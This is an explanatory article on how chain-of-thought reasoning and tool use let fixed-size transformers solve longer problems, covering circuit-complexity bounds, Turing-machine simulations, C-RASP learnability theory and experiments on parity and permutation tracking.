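# Chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use as ways to solve problems longer than those in training

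## What it means to extend a fixed-size model's computation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Its size is fixed, and it uses the same stack of operations to produce each piece, whether that piece completes a greeting or answers a hard sum. People still give these models problems of every size, including sizes not seen in training.

Two methods let a model put more computation into a bigger problem. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate text before its answer and reads that text back as it continues. In tool use, the model writes a command, and an outside program runs it and returns the result as text. Current AI systems commonly use both. It is less clear how far either method extends, for example whether a model trained on ten-step problems can solve one with ten thousand steps.

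### Tokens, layers and serial steps

Language models process text as tokens, which can be single characters but are more often fragments of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this architecture as a fixed number of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then updates every vector in two stages. Attention mixes in information from the current and earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector on its own. The model uses the last vector of the last layer to pick a new token, appends it to the text, and runs all the layers again. The context window is the amount of text the model can look back at, for instance 256,000 tokens.

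A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. Within a pass, a vector can draw only on vectors from the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. A model does far more work when reading a million tokens than when reading ten, but it does the extra work in parallel, so it cannot wait for the result of step 500 before starting step 501.

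He and colleagues measured this limit in practice. They trained small transformers to multiply sequences of elements from a group of 60, which is like tracking an icosahedron through a series of turns. Each turn acts on the result of all the earlier ones, and the order matters. The models had to answer without writing anything down, though in training they saw the correct running result at every position. Two-layer models kept track for about 8 turns, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. These figures exceed the number of layers, presumably because one layer can combine many neighbouring turns at once. For each model, the number of turns it can track levels off as the input gets longer.

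Theorists describe such wide, shallow computation with circuits. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. (A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.) A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, on the usual assumption that its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The Turing machine, the standard model of unrestricted computation, follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. Polynomial time is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length, and theorists usually treat these problems as the tractable ones. Most theorists believe that TC0 is much smaller than polynomial time,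 but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question as open.

### The parity of 11010010

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. The string 11010010 contains four 1s, so its parity is 0. A model can compute this in three ways.

The model can read eight digits and immediately write a single token, 0, but then it has to do all the counting inside one forward pass. If it answers a string of eight thousand digits this way, it still writes only one token.

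The model can write the running parity: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Each token gives the parity of the digits up to that point and depends only on the previous token and the next input digit. The parity flips if that digit is 1 and otherwise stays the same. The last token is the answer. A string of *n* digits therefore takes *n* tokens and *n* forward passes, each building on the previous pass's output. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that depth limits the number of serial steps a model can perform without writing intermediate tokens, and that writing *T* tokens raises this limit to *T*.

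A trace is the full record of reasoning, tool calls and tool results that leads to an answer, and the running parity is only one possible trace. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give another, which alternates the letters E and O until it has one letter more than the input has 1s. For 11010010, the trace is E, O, E, O, E, and the final E stands for even. A model writing this trace only has to compare the number of letters with the number of 1s, and never has to find its place in the input.

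The third way is to write a one-line program, `s.count("1") % 2`, and let an interpreter run it. If the string is already in a file or variable that the interpreter can read, the same line works for any number of digits. If the digits are only in the prompt, the model has to copy them into the program, so the program grows with the input. Copying is less work than counting, but Kraus and colleagues name copying arbitrary strings as one of two operations that transformers have trouble generalizing to longer inputs.

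| Method | What the model writes | Tokens for *n* digits | Tokens for 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | `0` | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | `1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0` | *n* | 1,000 |
| Program, digits copied in | `"11010010".count("1") % 2` | *n* + about 10 | about 1,010 |
| Program, string already stored | `s.count("1") % 2` | about 10 | about 10 |

The counts assume one token per digit and leave out the token or two in which the model repeats the interpreter's result.

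### Where the methods came from

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the "scratchpad", in which a transformer language model writes out its steps before answering. They wanted to address a limitation of the model's fixed number of layers, which prevents it from spending more computation on a harder problem before it answers. In their training text for 29 + 57, the right-hand column gives 6 and a carry of 1, the left-hand column plus the carry gives 8, and the final answer is 86. They trained models to add numbers of one to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained on answers alone failed completely on the longer sums, while the accuracy of models trained with the scratchpad rose steadily with model size.

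The next year Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar behaviour from large models without further training by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. One task was parity in everyday words. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. The examples involved two people, and the harder tests involved three or four. Prompts that asked for only the answer failed on those tests. Worked examples helped the larger models, though accuracy stayed below the two-person level.

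Wei and colleagues also tested whether extra tokens alone were enough. When models wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, accuracy on word problems stayed about the same as with no reasoning. According to He and colleagues, this is because filler whose content is fixed in advance adds width to a single pass but no depth. The written tokens have to carry results forward. When He and colleagues overwrote the running parity that their parity models were trained to write, accuracy fell to chance.

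Some authors still distinguish a scratchpad from a chain of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a workspace whose entries later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as a plain sequence. The theoretical work mostly ignores the difference, and "chain of thought" has come to cover both.

In November 2022, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) both had the model write Python programs and an interpreter run them. Chen and colleagues stressed loops, since a calculation that repeats 50 times takes 50 rounds of written arithmetic but only a few lines of code. In both methods, the model typically wrote the whole program in a single call, before seeing any result.

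A month earlier, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had described a looser arrangement. The model writes a thought and then a command, reads the result, and uses it to choose its next thought and command. This is interactive tool use, and most AI agents now use some version of it.

### What a tool can supply

An interpreter computes. It takes over serial steps that the model would otherwise have to write out, which is why it helps with parity.

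The tool in *ReAct* was a small interface for looking things up in Wikipedia. One command returned the first five sentences of an article, and another returned the next sentence containing a given phrase. Such a tool supplies facts but doesn't help a model compute parity. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of failures on questions that draw on more than one article. Invented facts or thoughts accounted for 56% of the failures with written reasoning alone and none with the lookup tool. The share due to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, rose from 16% to 47% with the tool.

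Other tools, such as an external memory, let a model store a result and retrieve it later, which matters most for models that have little memory of their own. A transformer's memory is its context, so it grows with the text, and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A fixed-memory model keeps a summary of constant size and updates it with each token. Recurrent networks work this way, as do state space models such as Mamba, which need less compute on long texts. A one-bit summary is enough for parity, but sorting requires the model to retain the whole list, and a long enough list overflows any fixed memory. Writing out reasoning does not help, since the model cannot retain what it wrote either. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove this limit and prove that interactive use of an external memory removes it.

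Many real tools do all of this at once. A command line on an ordinary computer runs programs, keeps files and searches them.

### Longer problems and longer traces

"Longer than in training" can refer to the problem or to the trace the model writes, and their lengths don't always grow together. If a model trained to write the running parity of strings of up to 20 digits is given 40 digits, both the input and the trace are twice the maximum training length. If the model instead calls a program on a stored string, the input can be longer than in training while the trace is not. The trace can also grow while the problem statement barely changes. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,023 moves with 10 discs and 2,047 with 11.

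A trace can still be long when a model uses a tool. Malach and colleagues trained models to add numbers digit by digit through commands to an external memory, so adding longer numbers produces a longer record of commands and results. The trace stays short if the model instead writes a program that contains the loop.

Written reasoning rarely allows such a shortcut. He and colleagues tried to shorten the chain on their 60-element problem by training four-layer models to write only every second running product, every fourth, and so on. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing with every shortened chain, and only the full chain, with one product per element, solved the task. Limited depth cannot fully explain this, because four-layer models from the same study could follow about 30 elements in one pass, so handling two at a time should have been possible. The models apparently did not learn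 to do this in training.

Length generalization means staying accurate on problems or traces longer than those in training. Formal definitions measure length differently. Malach and colleagues use the size of the problem. By their definition, a learning method generalizes if, for any tolerated error, there is some training size beyond which the trained model stays within that error on problems of every larger size. Kraus and colleagues count the input and the trace together, and require a model trained on all correct sequences up to a certain length to keep predicting the right next token up to some specified greater length. Experiments test less than either definition requires. For example, Nye and colleagues tested ten-digit sums, which were two digits longer than those in training.

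### Expressivity, learnability and execution

A model can fail on a long problem for any of three reasons, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others.

Expressivity concerns what some setting of the model's weights could compute, whether or not training would ever find that setting. Parity is in TC0, so nothing in principle stops a transformer from answering it without writing intermediate steps, and Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough in practice. But if TC0 is as small as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can track the turning icosahedron without writing intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, with enough of these steps, transformers can express every problem solvable in polynomial time.

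Learnability concerns what training on given examples produces, and parity is much harder in this respect. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on the error of an idealized learner that favours stable solutions in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*. For parity, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the string when the model answers in one pass, but only linearly when it writes a chain. A large upper bound does not prove that learning will fail, and models can learn one-pass parity under good conditions. In the study by He and colleagues, 15 of 18 models solved it when given the correct running parity as a training target at every position. Even when Kraus and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on written parity traces, the skill did not carry over to longer inputs without changes to the format.

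A model that has the right procedure must still execute every step correctly. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, then the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. Chen and colleagues give the example of 50 additions, each with a 90% chance of being correct, which are all correct less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step, the chance that every step succeeds falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 690.

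Gao and colleagues isolated this kind of failure. They replaced one number in each problem in a standard set of school word problems with a random integer of up to seven digits. The share of problems solved fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with written reasoning and from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. They then compared the written reasoning for 25 of the problems before and after the change. In 16 of them the wording was nearly identical, and the model had set up the problem as before but got the arithmetic wrong.

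## Theory: what problems written reasoning can solve in principle

Theorists who study expressivity work out which problems a transformer with ideal weights could solve with a given number of reasoning tokens. They usually state that number as a function of *n*, the length of the input, because a fixed number of tokens adds little to what the transformer can solve.

He and colleagues prove this for every transformer, whatever its training. Running a transformer a constant number of times is equivalent to running one circuit that is a few times deeper, whose depth still does not grow with input length. Fifty reasoning tokens may help on short inputs, but a transformer can only get beyond TC0 if it writes more tokens for longer inputs.

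### Rearranging five objects

Researchers use the term state tracking for tasks in which the solver has to keep an exact record of something that changes at every step. One such task starts with five objects in a row, ABCDE, and a list of instructions that each rearrange the row. The solver has to find the row after *n* instructions. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last to the front" then gives EBACD. In the opposite order, the same two instructions give AEBCD.

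The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S5. The 60 that amount to an even number of swaps combine in the same way as the 60 turns of the icosahedron in the previous section.

Reasoning tokens make the task easy because the model writes the row after each instruction, and each new row depends only on the previous row and the next instruction. A table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination of row and instruction, however long the list is.

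Without reasoning tokens, the model has to combine all the instructions in one pass. It can merge neighbouring instructions in parallel instead of working from left to right, because any two neighbours combine into a single rearrangement. The first round of computation merges the list in pairs, the next merges the pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand instructions take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly as the list gets longer, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

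Parity doesn't have this problem because the order of the digits doesn't matter. Counting the 1s is enough, and majority gates can do that in constant depth. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for S5. In 1986 David Barrington showed that S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with two-input gates. A constant-depth solution for S5 would therefore give one for every problem in NC1. Most theorists doubt that such a solution exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

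If they are right, a transformer without a chain does not do noticeably better than guessing on long enough random lists, and guessing succeeds one time in 60. He and colleagues show this for all shallow procedures, using an earlier theorem about the 60-element group. They also gave the problem in words to open-weight reasoning models, and when they erased the models' reasoning before the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The theory doesn't predict the size of that drop, because nobody knows how much of that mathematics a model can do in a single pass.

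### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial chains

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power grows with the length of its chain.

| Reasoning tokens, in proportion to | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| log *n* | only problems in logarithmic space |
| *n* | every regular language, including S5 |
| *n*² | also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
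| any fixed power of *n* | exactly the problems in polynomial time |

Logarithmic space is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve with working memory that grows only logarithmically with input length. This class may be larger than TC0, but Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of reasoning steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter result, under which transformers with logarithmic chains remain in TC0.

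Such short chains add little because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic chain might have ten tokens. If each token is one of two symbols, only 1,024 chains are possible. For each chain, the circuit tests whether every token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. The number of possible chains grows only as a power of the input length *n*, so the circuit keeps a polynomial size and a constant depth.

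A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize. The machine has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. Parity needs two states and S5 needs 120. A transformer with a linear chain writes the machine's state after each symbol, just as it writes the row of objects.

The upper and lower bounds match in the polynomial result, but Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is probably impractical. For an input of 10,000 tokens, even *n*² steps would be 100 million.

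These results follow from a pair of bounds. Let TIME(*r*) be the problems a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to *r*(*n*), and let CoT(*r*) be the problems a transformer solves with a number of reasoning tokens proportional to *r*(*n*). For *r*(*n*) at least *n*, and ignoring logarithmic factors on the right:

TIME(*r*) ⊆ CoT(*r*) ⊆ TIME(*r*² + *n*²)

The right-hand part holds because a Turing machine can simulate a transformer. A transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so reading *n* tokens and writing *r* more takes at most about (*n* + *r*)² comparisons, each involving only short numbers. Therefore, if a problem takes a Turing machine at least *n*⁴ steps, a transformer needs at least about *n*² tokens to solve it.

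### Running a Turing machine one token at a time

To prove the left-hand part, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine with one token per step. At each step, the machine writes a symbol in the tape cell under its head, moves the head left or right, and changes its internal state.

A transformer cannot overwrite its earlier text, and copying out the whole tape after every step would take far too many tokens. In the construction, each token instead records a single change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose the head starts on cell 1 and the first four tokens record these changes:

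1. write X, move right
2. write Y, move right
3. write Z, move left
4. write W, move left

To write the fifth token, the transformer needs the symbol under the head. It first adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, which puts the head back on cell 1. It then finds the most recent step when the head was on that cell, which is step 1, and reads the symbol written there, X. A feed-forward network applies the rule table to X and the current state to produce the next token. If the head had never visited the cell, the symbol would come from the original input or be blank.

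Attention computes averages, which complicates the search for the matching step. After *i* tokens, a head position of 3 appears as 3/*i*, so the same cell looks different at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by rescaling the pair (3/*i*, 1/*i*) to a fixed length, which gives the same vector for every *i*. Attention compares these vectors by their inner product, which is largest only when the two positions are equal. Layer normalization, a rescaling step that most transformers already contain, performs most of this computation.

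Li and colleagues prove a related result about circuits. A transformer can compute any circuit by writing the value of one gate per token, in an order that puts each gate after those that feed into it. It looks up the inputs it needs among earlier tokens, so a chain of *T* tokens is enough for any circuit with *T* gates, however deep. But this construction builds the circuit's wiring into the model, and each input length has its own circuit, so the model can differ for each length. The result does not show that one model could handle all lengths, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for all lengths.

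Li and colleagues also trained transformers on permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Models using a chain of thought solved these tasks with few layers, while those without one needed many layers or failed.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason without writing tokens, either by running the same layers repeatedly over the whole text or by feeding their last internal vector back in as the next input. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that the number of repetitions such a model needs depends on a circuit's depth, while the length of a written chain depends on the number of gates. Hidden reasoning can therefore use the pairwise merging that S5 allows. On lists of 64 elements from a group of this kind, a model with repeated layers scored 0.8% with four repetitions and 100% with six, which is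 exactly the number of rounds needed to merge 64 elements in pairs. Written reasoning scored 0.8% with 16 tokens and 100% with 32. The comparison somewhat favors hidden reasoning, because each repetition recomputes the whole text and the proof lets the model's internal vectors grow with the circuit. A model that writes its reasoning can also choose each token at random, which lets it run randomized algorithms. Under a standard assumption, it can estimate the number of solutions to some problems where hidden reasoning without random choices cannot.

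### Longer chains solve more problems

The bounds that relate chains to Turing machines are too loose to show whether *n*² tokens can solve any problem that *n* tokens cannot. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) settles this by proving that, for any well-behaved function *r*(*n*) that is at least *n* and any ε greater than 0, *r*^(1+ε) tokens can solve strictly more problems than *r* tokens. For example, *n*^1.01 tokens can solve some problems that *n* tokens cannot.

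The usual way to prove such a theorem is to build a machine that simulates every weaker machine and then gives the opposite answer. It is unclear how one transformer would take another as input and simulate it, so Le and colleagues instead began with a crude separation. A Turing machine can imitate an *r*-token transformer in at most about *r*³ steps. A 1965 theorem shows that some problems can be solved in *r*⁹ steps but not in *r*³. A transformer with *r*⁹ tokens can solve those problems too, so a transformer can solve more problems with *r*⁹ tokens than with *r*.

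They then narrowed the gap with a technique called padding. Suppose, for contradiction, that transformers can solve exactly the same problems with *n* tokens as with *n*² tokens. Take any problem that some transformer solves with *n*³ tokens.

1. Add *n*^1.5 stars to the end of each input. The padded input has a length *N* of about *n*^1.5. A transformer that ignores the stars still needs *n*³ tokens, but this is now only about *N*².
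2. By assumption, *N* tokens do as much as *N*² tokens. Some second transformer therefore solves the padded problem with about *N* tokens, which is about *n*^1.5.
3. A third transformer takes the original input without stars. It writes the stars itself as its first reasoning tokens and then continues as the second transformer would. In total it needs a number of tokens proportional to *n*^1.5, which is below *n*² for long inputs.

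Every problem solvable with *n*³ tokens would then be solvable with *n*² tokens, and so with *n*. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9. But more problems are solvable with *n*⁹ tokens than with *n*, so the assumption is false. Smaller values of ε only require more repetitions.

Padding is a standard technique for Turing machines, but it is awkward for transformers because every token can attend to the padding tokens. Le and colleagues add layers that hide the padding from later tokens, carry the model's result across it, and produce new padding tokens at the right steps.

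The theorem does not depend on any unproven assumption about TC0. It shows that no reasoning budget set at a fixed power of *n* is enough for every solvable problem. But it does not identify a familiar problem that needs the extra tokens, and it does not cover chains shorter than the input. It is also unknown whether a smaller increase, by a power of log *r*, would be enough to solve more problems.

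### How short a chain can be

Theorists can show how many tokens a problem requires only by proving that no method solves it with fewer. Turing machines help little, because nobody has proved a useful minimum running time for most practical problems. The existing results therefore use simplified models of attention.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study transformers in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. They prove that the chain's length must grow at least in proportion to the input's length for parity, multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. For each problem, they also give a chain whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. The school method of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers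 takes about *n*² steps, but a chain based on the Fourier transform takes about *n* log *n*.

The proof for parity assumes that a much shorter chain exists. One can fix a small share of the input digits so that the attention heads focus on them, leaving each token in the chain dependent on only a constant number of the remaining digits. Because the chain is short, all its tokens together depend on only a small part of the input. Fixing that part too fixes the entire chain, including the answer, while most digits can still change. But changing any one of those digits changes the parity, so the short chain must sometimes give the wrong answer.

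By the same argument, a transformer of this kind either needs no chain to recognize a given regular language or needs one whose length is at least proportional to the input length. Amiri and colleagues also show that if the model writes only dots before its answer, instead of reasoning steps, the number of dots it needs for parity grows faster than any power of *n*.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, model a different weakness. They assume that if the text is cut at an arbitrary point, only a fixed number of bits of summary and a fixed number of individual tokens can cross the cut during one pass. They too find that the chain must grow in proportion to the input for path-finding in a network. The same holds for deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, and for checking whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of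 a given number.

The two models disagree about parity. In the model of Tomlinson and colleagues, a one-bit summary can carry the parity across the cut, so no chain of thought is necessary. In their model, the majority problem is hard, although a TC0 circuit solves it with a single gate. Such lower bounds therefore depend on which limit of attention the theorist models. The result for path-finding is more convincing because both models support it.

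Some hard problems can be solved with a chain shorter than the input. Suppose each entry in a list points to another entry, and the task is to follow *k* pointers. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, in their model, this task requires reasoning, but the number of tokens depends on *k*, not on the length of the list.

Experiments broadly fit the theory. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's token use on their three problems grew roughly in proportion to input size, and that frontier models did much worse under tight token limits. The models often used far more tokens than the theory requires, so their reasoning could be shortened by a constant factor.

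That saving can be limited in small transformers. Amiri and colleagues trained models on parity with up to 500 digits, and the models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third running parity, but not when it was much sparser. Xu and Sato's 32-token chains had one token for every two elements. By contrast, He and colleagues' models failed whenever they skipped elements of the 60-element group. Xu and Sato tried two training methods and reported the better result, so the difference may come from training.

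### Assumptions behind the proofs

The constructions describe idealized transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total text length, so that the model can tell all positions apart, whereas real models store numbers in 16 or even 8 bits at any length. Their construction also uses a slightly modified form of layer normalization, and attention that attends only to the highest-scoring positions. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. As the text grows, the many small weights can together outweigh the one position that matters.

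*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) removes most of these idealizations. Its transformer simulates a Turing machine with softmax attention and rounded numbers, and a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But the number of layers and the size of the vectors have to grow with the logarithm of the longest computation, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles both. Any one model therefore works only for computations up to a length fixed in advance, though that length can be very large. Brösamle and Eckstein know of only one construction with softmax attention and a model of completely fixed size, and it needs exponentially many tokens.

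They also tested whether their theory predicts the behaviour of trained models better than the older one does. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search, writing out every step. The models failed beyond a certain context length. The older theory suggests that higher precision should help, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Larger models did better, as Brösamle and Eckstein had predicted. Small models also solved very hard puzzles if they regularly wrote a summary and continued from that alone. In theory, the context then only has to be as long as the memory the computation uses, however many steps the computation takes.

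Assumptions about precision and position can make a large difference to what a model can solve. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models with fixed precision and no information about the order of the input. Such a model can tell whether a text contains exactly five *a*s, but not whether it contains more *a*s than *b*s, because a rounded sum stops changing once it includes enough equal terms. Feeding tokens back into the model does not let it solve more problems, and if it never stops writing, it eventually repeats a fixed cycle of tokens. This result does not apply directly to practical language models, because they encode positions. Li and colleagues also keep precision constant, but they let the vectors grow with the logarithm of the text length, which leaves room to encode every position.

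All the constructions rely on weights chosen by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the upper limits apply to every transformer that fits their model, including trained ones, but that a construction does not show that training would find such weights.

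## Theory: when reasoning learned on short problems carries over to long ones

Training has to find suitable weights from examples of limited length. Many settings of the weights fit the same short examples but give different answers on longer ones, so length generalization depends on which setting training reaches.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that two rules that agree on every short problem make equally large errors on the full range of problems, averaged over all possible target functions that fit the short ones. For example, a model trained on three-digit sums could learn to ignore every digit after the third without contradicting its training data. People extend addition correctly because they assume that every column works the same way. A learner needs some such assumption too,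 so a theory of length generalization has to describe which solutions trained transformers favour.

### An idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, assume that training favours simple solutions. For each context length *n*, their idealized learner picks a transformer that gives the right output on every input up to length *n*/2 and is close to the simplest that does. Their measure of complexity adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that links positions based only on where they are. The transformers must also perform the same computation wherever in the context window the problem starts. The learner generalizes if the transformer it picks is right on all inputs up to length *n*.

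They prove that this happens for every large enough *n*, with complexity that stays bounded, exactly when a single transformer-like object can solve the task at all lengths. This object can use positions only to relate those that are close together and to follow a repeating cycle, such as odd and even.

The proof works by elimination. If such a solution exists, the learner never needs an algorithm much more complex than that solution, and only finitely many distinct algorithms are that simple. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so the learner discards it once the training data includes that input. Beyond some training length, only correct algorithms remain.

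Huang, Yang and colleagues do not calculate that training length. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Izzo, Nichani and Lee, gives the first bounds on it, for several simplified settings. A larger uncertainty is whether real training resembles the idealized learner at all, because nobody trains on every input up to some length, and standard training does not minimize this measure of complexity. The main evidence for the theory is that, as it predicts, small transformers trained from scratch in experiments tend to generalize on the tasks it covers and fail on others.

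### Programs that count

To show that a task meets the condition, researchers usually write a program for it in C-RASP, a small language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. A program computes something at each position of a text from that position and the earlier ones. It can

- check which symbol is at the position;
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not";
- count the positions so far at which a condition holds;
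- add, subtract and compare counts.

An extended version can also look back a fixed number of positions and follow a repeating cycle. The idealized learner generalizes on every task that has a program in the extended version.

Transformers can count easily because an attention head that weights all earlier tokens equally computes the fraction of them that have some property. To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a program compares two counts. To check that a string has the form ababab, it subtracts the number of *b*s so far from the number of *a*s. The difference must be 0 or 1 at every position and 0 at the end.

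Parity has no C-RASP program, although a transformer can express it. The flip-flop task has no C-RASP program either. Its input is a sequence of the instructions "write a", "write b" and "wait", in any order, and the task is to identify the last letter written. Looking back a fixed distance is not enough, because any number of waits can follow the last write instruction.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) establishes exactly which regular languages have C-RASP programs and gives an efficient procedure for checking any given one. No group with more than one element qualifies, which excludes even the simplest rotations. The theory therefore predicts that a transformer that answers immediately will not learn to track such changes at all lengths. This prediction is less certain than the guarantee of success, because nobody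 has shown that every task on which the idealized learner generalizes has a C-RASP program.

Written reasoning changes which tasks qualify. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended C-RASP to chains of thought, and Kraus and colleagues use a similar definition. In this extension, a program has one condition for each token it might write, and it writes the token whose condition holds at the end of the text so far. Such a program exists for the trace of alternating Es and Os described earlier, so at least the idealized learner can learn parity at all lengths with this chain.

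### A limit for chains with a finite alphabet

Kraus and colleagues then prove that, if the model's vocabulary is finite, chains that a C-RASP program can write solve only problems in TC0, however long the chains are. This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's polynomial-time result, because that result does not require the solution to be learnable from short examples.

The proof depends on what the chain can use from the input. Suppose the program keeps three counts over an input of 1,000 bits. Each count is between 0 and 1,000, so there are about a billion possible combinations, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The chain's only other access to the input is through a few counts taken just before the input ends, so two inputs that match on all these counts lead to the same chain and answer.

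A circuit of constant depth can compute these counts and then look up the answer in a table. The table has one entry for each combination of counts, so its size grows polynomially with the input length. Computing an entry might take a trillion-token chain of thought, but the circuit only has to read the result.

So no chain of this kind works at all lengths for the five-object task S5, provided that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Kraus and colleagues prove this limit for models with learned position encodings or none. They expect it to hold for rotary encodings too, which many current models use, because other researchers have translated transformers with these encodings into C-RASP.

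The theorem implies less about any particular trained model. For a problem outside TC0, it shows that for some function *f*, generalization from training length *n* to length *f*(*n*) fails for infinitely many *n*. This function may grow extremely fast, and the learner may still succeed at infinitely many other training lengths. The theorem also concerns the idealized learner, not ordinary training. A model trained on lists of 30 permutations that also handles lists of 60 would not contradict the theorem, which rules out a guarantee that holds for every longer length.

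### Repeated text and overwritten values

Two operations stand in the way of a more general procedure, and simulating a Turing machine seems to require both.

A transformer can copy a string by finding the last few symbols it wrote in the original and writing the symbol that follows them. This can fail when those symbols appear more than once, as in "abcabd", where both *c* and *d* follow "ab". Matching more symbols makes repeats rarer, but for any fixed number of symbols, a long enough string contains a repeat. For example, an alphabet of two symbols has only eight different triples, so any string of 11 symbols, which contains nine triples, repeats at least one. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) avoids this problem by excluding inputs and computations that repeat a sequence of some fixed length.

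The same ambiguity arises when a model must return to a particular place in its input. Computing running parity requires this at every step, because the model must find the next unread digit among many identical ones.

The other operation is finding the latest value of something that changes. If a trace records that a cell on the tape contained 0, then 1, then 0, the current value is 0. If the record were 0, 0, 1, the counts of 0s and 1s would be the same, but the current value would be 1. This is the flip-flop task with other cells' entries in place of the waits.

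### Signposts and a log of changes

To get around both obstacles, Kraus and colleagues give each cell of the tape a unique token, which they call a signpost. They also have the model record each change as a single token that includes the old value, for example 0→1.

An example machine has two states, P and Q. In state P it flips the symbol under its head, moves right and switches to Q. In state Q it leaves the symbol unchanged, moves left and switches to P. The tape starts with 0 in the first cell and 1 in the second, so the input with signposts is `0 s1 1 s2`. The model writes four tokens per step: the state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change.

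| Step | Tokens | First cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `P s1 : 0→1` | 1 |
| 2 | `Q s2 : keep` | 1 |
| 3 | `P s1 : 1→0` | 0 |
| 4 | `Q s2 : keep` | 0 |
| 5 | `P s1 :` … | |

At the separator in step 5, the model computes the current symbol in the first cell by finding every earlier mention of s1 and counting the changes.

| Symbol | Present at the start | Changes to it | Changes from it | Balance |
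|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

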